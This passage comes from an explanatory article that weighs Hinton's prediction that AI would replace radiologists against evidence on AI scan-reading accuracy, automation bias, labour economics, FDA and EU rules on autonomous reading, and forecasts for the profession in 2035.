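| Critical findings, simulated reading | Detected 95.0% | Radiologists: 84.4% | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* |

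The pancreatic result combines eight studies that used different kinds of scan and doctors with different levels of experience, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Whether AI does better than doctors depends a good deal on which doctors it is compared with. In the emergency patients, the AI did better than the doctors who are often the first to look at an X-ray, but worse than the specialist.

### General-purpose models

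Scans are not the main training data for chatbots, but chatbots can interpret images, and researchers have tested them on radiology quizzes. Radiologists did not outperform OpenAI's GPT-4V on the difficult "Case of the Day" questions from the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 meeting, and GPT-4o and o1 were about as accurate as senior radiologists on the 2024 questions, according to Suh (2026).

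Datta and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 hard cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. Two months later the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of the trainees. In July 2026 a model trained on one health system's own brain scans outperformed GPT-5 at reading them (Sidharthan, 2026, *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans*).

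Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. A quiz is also easier than hospital work in one important way, because someone has chosen a case with something to find.

### Why results shrink in hospitals

Early programs each looked for one thing, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Running many single-purpose programs together doesn't solve this problem, because their false alarms add up. If software checks a healthy person's scan for 146 conditions, each with 95% specificity, it will raise about seven false alarms on average.

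Models like RADAR have gone a long way towards removing the one-finding limit, though possibly with some loss of accuracy. *Super-Generalist* (2026) reports that general CT models consistently do worse than models that also draw on specialist ones. But Merlin, a general CT model from Stanford, beat specialised tools at the tasks those tools were built for, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026).

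Another limit is test data from a single site. A network can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients and do worse elsewhere, a version of Bengio's worry about surface regularities. Developers now check for this more often. In *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained their model on 15,331 scans and tested it on 44,098 from three outside sites. DAMO Academy released RADAR's code and weights, which let a team in Tokyo test it on patients from Beijing within two months.

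Progress on unusual images is less clear. In the lung-nodule study, the commercial programs did worse on scans with several nodules and on large masses, which a radiologist would be unlikely to miss. Fracture programs in the systematic review detected only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (fluid in the joint). Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than humans on average will make some mistakes that they would not. A patient can also have a condition that isn't among the 146 on RADAR's list.

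Doctors may also trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI. Inexperienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. Agarwal's radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight, so simply telling doctors to trust it more, or less, would not fix both problems.

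Better models do not remove this limit, because although they give fewer wrong prompts, they also give doctors less reason to check. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If so, hospitals that rely on AI will still have to teach new radiologists to read scans without it.

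### The ten-year date: October 2026

By the latest date Hinton allowed, his claim that AI would read scans better than radiologists was true of some scans. It holds best for abdominal CT, where RADAR outperformed most radiologists at detecting a long list of conditions, though it did not beat the best of them and the comparison covered only 300 patients. It probably also holds for a few cancer tasks, such as finding stomach tumours on CT. In breast screening, AI has proved able to replace much of the second radiologist's work, which is less than Hinton claimed but is supported by much stronger evidence.

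The claim does not hold for the commercial programs that researchers compared with radiologists on lung nodules and fractures, or with an expert reader on emergency chest X-rays. Some of those programs are older than RADAR, and a newer model might do better. There is too little evidence to say whether the claim holds for rare conditions, or for choosing between possible diagnoses when the doctor also has the patient's history and earlier scans. Researchers still need to test the newest general-purpose models against radiologists on ordinary hospital scans.

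Hinton was therefore closer to right in 2026 than in 2021. "Too early" reasonably describes his error about reading scans, as long as the software keeps improving on the images it still gets wrong.

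## What the remark is taken to show about AI and jobs

AI now reads some scans better than most radiologists, yet hospitals still can't hire enough radiologists. People who cite Hinton's remark explain this in different ways, and what they expect to happen to other jobs depends largely on their explanation.

### Tasks and jobs

The most common explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over one task without taking over the job. Labour economists such as David Autor of MIT have analysed automation this way since the early 2000s. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, opens with Hinton's remark and responds: "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job." It draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book in which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that people must often do a job's tasks together. A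 radiologist who sees a shadow on a lung checks the patient's history, decides how urgent the finding is, tells the treating doctor and signs the report. Having a machine read the scan saves little time if the radiologist has to look at it again to do the rest.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discussed the remark at length in their book *Prediction Machines*. Gans quotes their conclusion that people would keep five roles in medical imaging, "at least in the short and medium term": choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. The book left open whether these roles would go to radiologists, other specialists, or a new kind of doctor who both reads scans and analyses biopsies. The task argument is therefore a better reason to expect that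 people will still work in medical imaging than to expect that those people will be radiologists.

How much the argument helps radiologists depends on how they spend their time. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study which found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more time supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests for scans. A commenter on the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely, with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies a night. At three minutes each, 200 studies would fill a ten-hour shift.

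### How many more scans would keep radiologists busy

Suppose that radiologists spend 36 minutes of every 100 on reading scans, and AI halves that time. The same scans then need 18 minutes of reading and 64 minutes of other work, or 82 minutes in total. Labour per scan falls by 18%, so radiologists will work the same total hours if the number of scans rises by 22% (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). If radiologists did nothing but read, labour per scan would fall by half, and the number of scans would have to double to keep their hours the same.

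The 22% figure holds only if the other work grows in step with the number of scans. That is a reasonable assumption for supervising examinations and phoning doctors with results, but less so for teaching. If none of the other work grew, extra reading alone would have to fill the 18 minutes saved, and the number of scans would again have to double.

| Radiologist's work | Extra scans needed if AI halves reading time | Extra scans needed if AI does all the reading |
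|---|---|---|
| 36% reading; other work grows with scans | 22% | 56% |
| 36% reading; other work stays fixed | 100% | No increase is enough |
| Reading only | 100% | No increase is enough |

Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A 22% rise within a decade is therefore realistic, but a doubling would require a much larger change in how doctors use scans.

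### Elastic demand and the end of film

Hinton now gives elastic demand as the first reason his forecast failed. Demand is elastic when it rises strongly as a service gets cheaper or faster. If it rises enough to outweigh the labour saved on each scan, radiologists have more work than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

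Mousa's example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch. For emergency patients who had gone home, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs.

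The example shows that demand for scans can grow quickly, but faster scanners contributed to the growth along with digital images. The productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital, while the 60% figure covers imaging across the United States.

A larger problem with the comparison to AI is that every additional digital scan still needed a radiologist, even though digital images helped radiologists read faster. Elastic demand would not protect radiologists' reading work if AI reported scans without them. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton himself expects the number of scans to keep growing while AI takes over almost all the reading.

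### The canary argument

Gans thinks radiologists are a signal of how AI will affect other jobs, as canaries were a signal of whether the air in a mine was safe. Radiology looked unusually easy to automate because it had digital images, a lot of pattern recognition and clear benchmarks. Its survival therefore "should give us more confidence that AI will not displace humans", although its decline would not have proved that other jobs were doomed, just as a canary could die of something other than gas. He calls the signal imperfect but very informative.

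This reassuring reading has become popular with technology executives. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article, reports that executives brought up radiology several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and that a White House paper on AI and the economy mentioned it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused one task with the whole job. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, uses radiology to argue that AI can change a job without replacing it.

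The economist Christoph Herpfer compares radiologists to accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their routine calculations. He thinks most jobs are "reasonably safe" in the medium run, unless AI leaps to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. That is a large exception, because many people who forecast mass job losses expect roughly that kind of AI.

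The canary argument also assumes that radiologists have faced the same threat from AI that other workers will. Radiologists have worked alongside AI for years, but US hospitals have had little chance to replace them with it, because few programs have permission to work without a doctor. Radiology's survival so far is therefore good evidence about how AI affects jobs when it assists workers, but weak evidence about what happens when it works alone.

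### Call centres and other less protected jobs

Hinton does not think that what happened in radiology will happen in every job. His counterexample is call centres, where he thinks demand is much less elastic because customers mostly ring to complain about a bill or ask for a cheaper account. He expects AI to know the right answers better than the badly paid, poorly trained staff, and to replace all of them.

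His interviewer replied with an argument from companies that build AI for customer service. They say AI handles simple requests, such as password resets, and leaves staff more time for difficult calls. That would keep all the staff employed only if the remaining calls became much longer. If AI took 60% of calls, the other 40% would have to last two and a half times as long, assuming they were of average length before.

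One of Mousa's commenters accepted that demand matters but thought regulation and payment rules explained much more of radiologists' success. The commenter therefore expected a different outcome for workers without those protections, such as software developers. Mousa agrees that some work is easier to automate, such as content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. But she thinks many skilled jobs resemble radiology, with varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, and that AI will at first create more work in them.

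### Rules on reading without a radiologist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats imaging software differently depending on whether a doctor also reads the scan. The maker of an assistive program mainly has to show that the program performs as well as one already on the market. The maker of an autonomous program must also show that the program will reject images it can't handle, such as blurry ones or those from an unusual scanner. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It can be used only for adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

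Radiologists have argued for caution. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on a pathway for autonomous AI in radiology, saying that programs often performed poorly on varied groups of patients, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Both bodies represent people whose jobs are at stake, but there is evidence for their concern. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. The FDA has stayed cautious about assistive tools as well. In April 2026 it rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from its usual review before sale, AuntMinnie reported.

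A program with FDA approval would still have to earn money. Medicare and Medicaid (public insurance for poorer Americans) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Malpractice insurers are also wary, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Mousa says their contracts now often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company behind IDx-DR deals with this by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow its instructions. Vendors of current radiology tools disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.

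Europe has begun to relax its rules. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must still read each of the others, and the certificate does not cover women who have symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates and returns the site to full radiologist reading if those rates move outside set limits.

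In the main study behind Vara's software, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists read the mammograms and chose when to use AI support, so the study did not test autonomous use. Whether screening programmes adopt the autonomous version will depend on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect them to do so immediately. Still, the certificate shows that regulators can remove legal protection one task at a time.

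### The dispute over Katz and Lubarsky

Some US hospital executives want a similar change. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel held by Crain's New York Business that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. He proposed letting AI read breast screening images first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones, and asked the other executives why they shouldn't push New York to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

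Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Quality standards*, any physician who interprets mammograms independently must hold a state medical licence, among other qualifications. These rules are written on the assumption that a doctor does the reading, so changing New York's law alone would probably not be enough to let AI replace the doctor.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that his hospitals' AI was "actually better than human beings" at finding breast cancer. He said a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. In April he complained that headlines had misrepresented the discussion. He said he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, which AI reads correctly 99.97% of the time, "as good as a radiologist". His network was not getting rid of any radiologists and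 was turning patients away because it had too few, according to DistilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says*.

Lubarsky's clarification narrowed his claim but kept his figure, since three errors in 10,000 is 99.97% correct. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because few women at a screening have cancer. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about eight women per 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at the screening or before the next one. A program that called every mammogram normal would have been right about 99.2% of the time. If Lubarsky's figure is correct, his program does much better, but a hospital would also need to know how many healthy women it flags.

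Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause "patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, said that technology should strengthen doctors' judgment, not replace it. Radiologists were involved in every reading in the Swedish and German studies, so the results don't justify Katz's confidence or Suhail's certainty that AI-only reading would harm patients.

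Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists would save. Their labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, he said in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. His argument is weaker for Lubarsky's network, which loses patients to competitors because it can't read all their scans. AI could bring in more revenue there without replacing anyone.

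### Lessons for forecasting

Gans trusts Hinton's expertise on the prediction but not on the advice. He thinks scientists too often use their knowledge to call for actions they don't fully understand. In *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, Smith (2025) extends the criticism to AI engineers, arguing that they know their models better than anyone but don't know what a radiologist does at work. Hinton's admission that he based his idea of the profession on one former student supports both arguments.

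The forecast is also hard to score. Chicago Booth Review says that Hinton "was not wrong in terms of the technology", while Herpfer says the exact opposite of his prediction has happened. These claims are compatible because the first is about what AI can do and the second is about jobs. Hinton could have avoided some of the confusion by specifying the scans, the radiologists and the setting. For example, researchers could have tested a prediction that by October 2026 a program would find more disease than the average radiologist, with no more false alarms, on ordinary CT scans from hospitals that had not supplied its training data.

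Sceptics now cite the remark to cast doubt on newer and broader forecasts. Chicago Booth Review mentions it alongside a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It also cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Smith uses Hinton's failure similarly, though he allows that Hinton "might someday be right".

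Others think AI can now do most of what Hinton predicted. Amodei said in a podcast that AI had already taken over radiologists' core function, a claim Radiology Business called false. Katz thinks regulation is the only obstacle, at least for some scans.

One failed forecast is little evidence against other forecasts, especially when people remember it because it failed. Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2025 Gans wrote that AI was "far, far away" from taking an image and diagnosing it without being told what to look for. The following September, DAMO Academy published RADAR, which checks a CT scan for 146 conditions at once. Mousa's statement that every question needs a new model became outdated just as quickly. By June 2026 several companies had general models that drafted radiology reports. The FDA had not authorised any of them, but radiology practices were using some in research studies,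 according to Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

Hinton's failed forecast is therefore a reason to doubt Amodei's only if some cause of the failure still applies. One cause was that the software could do only narrow tasks, which is becoming less true. Licensing still protects doctors but does little for most office workers, and how much demand rises when prices fall varies from job to job. The most general cause is that one task is hard to separate from the rest of a job, but this also matters less as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

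### Three forecasts for 2035

Radiologists disagree about the next decade as well. For *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) each independently wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. All three expect AI to handle most routine scans and radiologists to remain responsible for the results, but they disagree about how many radiologists there will be and how well they will live.

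Amine Korchi, a radiologist, expects the profession to grow, because AI will increase demand for imaging more than it increases each radiologist's output. Jan Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with harder and more interesting jobs. Christoph Agten, also a radiologist, expects the profession to split. A few specialists would handle difficult cases and supervise the AI for high pay, while others would perform procedures by hand. A large remote workforce would check AI reports for little more than a trainee's salary.

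In terms of the worked example, Korchi expects the number of scans to rise faster than labour per scan falls, and Beger expects the reverse. The Swedish trial and a British one, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading of mammograms by 46%, do not show which of them is right, because a hospital can use the time saved to do more scans or to employ fewer people. Agten's forecast has the least evidence so far. Readers objected that European rules require a radiologist to sign off on reports, but Vara's certificate weakens that objection for normal mammograms.

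Automation could also remove the work that beginners learn from. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warn that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to the occupation. Their evidence is about technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, and it doesn't show this happening yet. They report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

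Radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by reading thousands of normal scans, so trainees may not develop this skill fully if they see the AI's answer first. Beger and colleagues distinguish between trainees who never acquire a skill, doctors who lose one they had, and people who learn the AI's mistakes. They consider it an open question whether any of this will happen across a whole specialty. Hospitals could guard against these problems by having residents read some routine scans before seeing the AI's answer, though that would use up part of the time the software saves.
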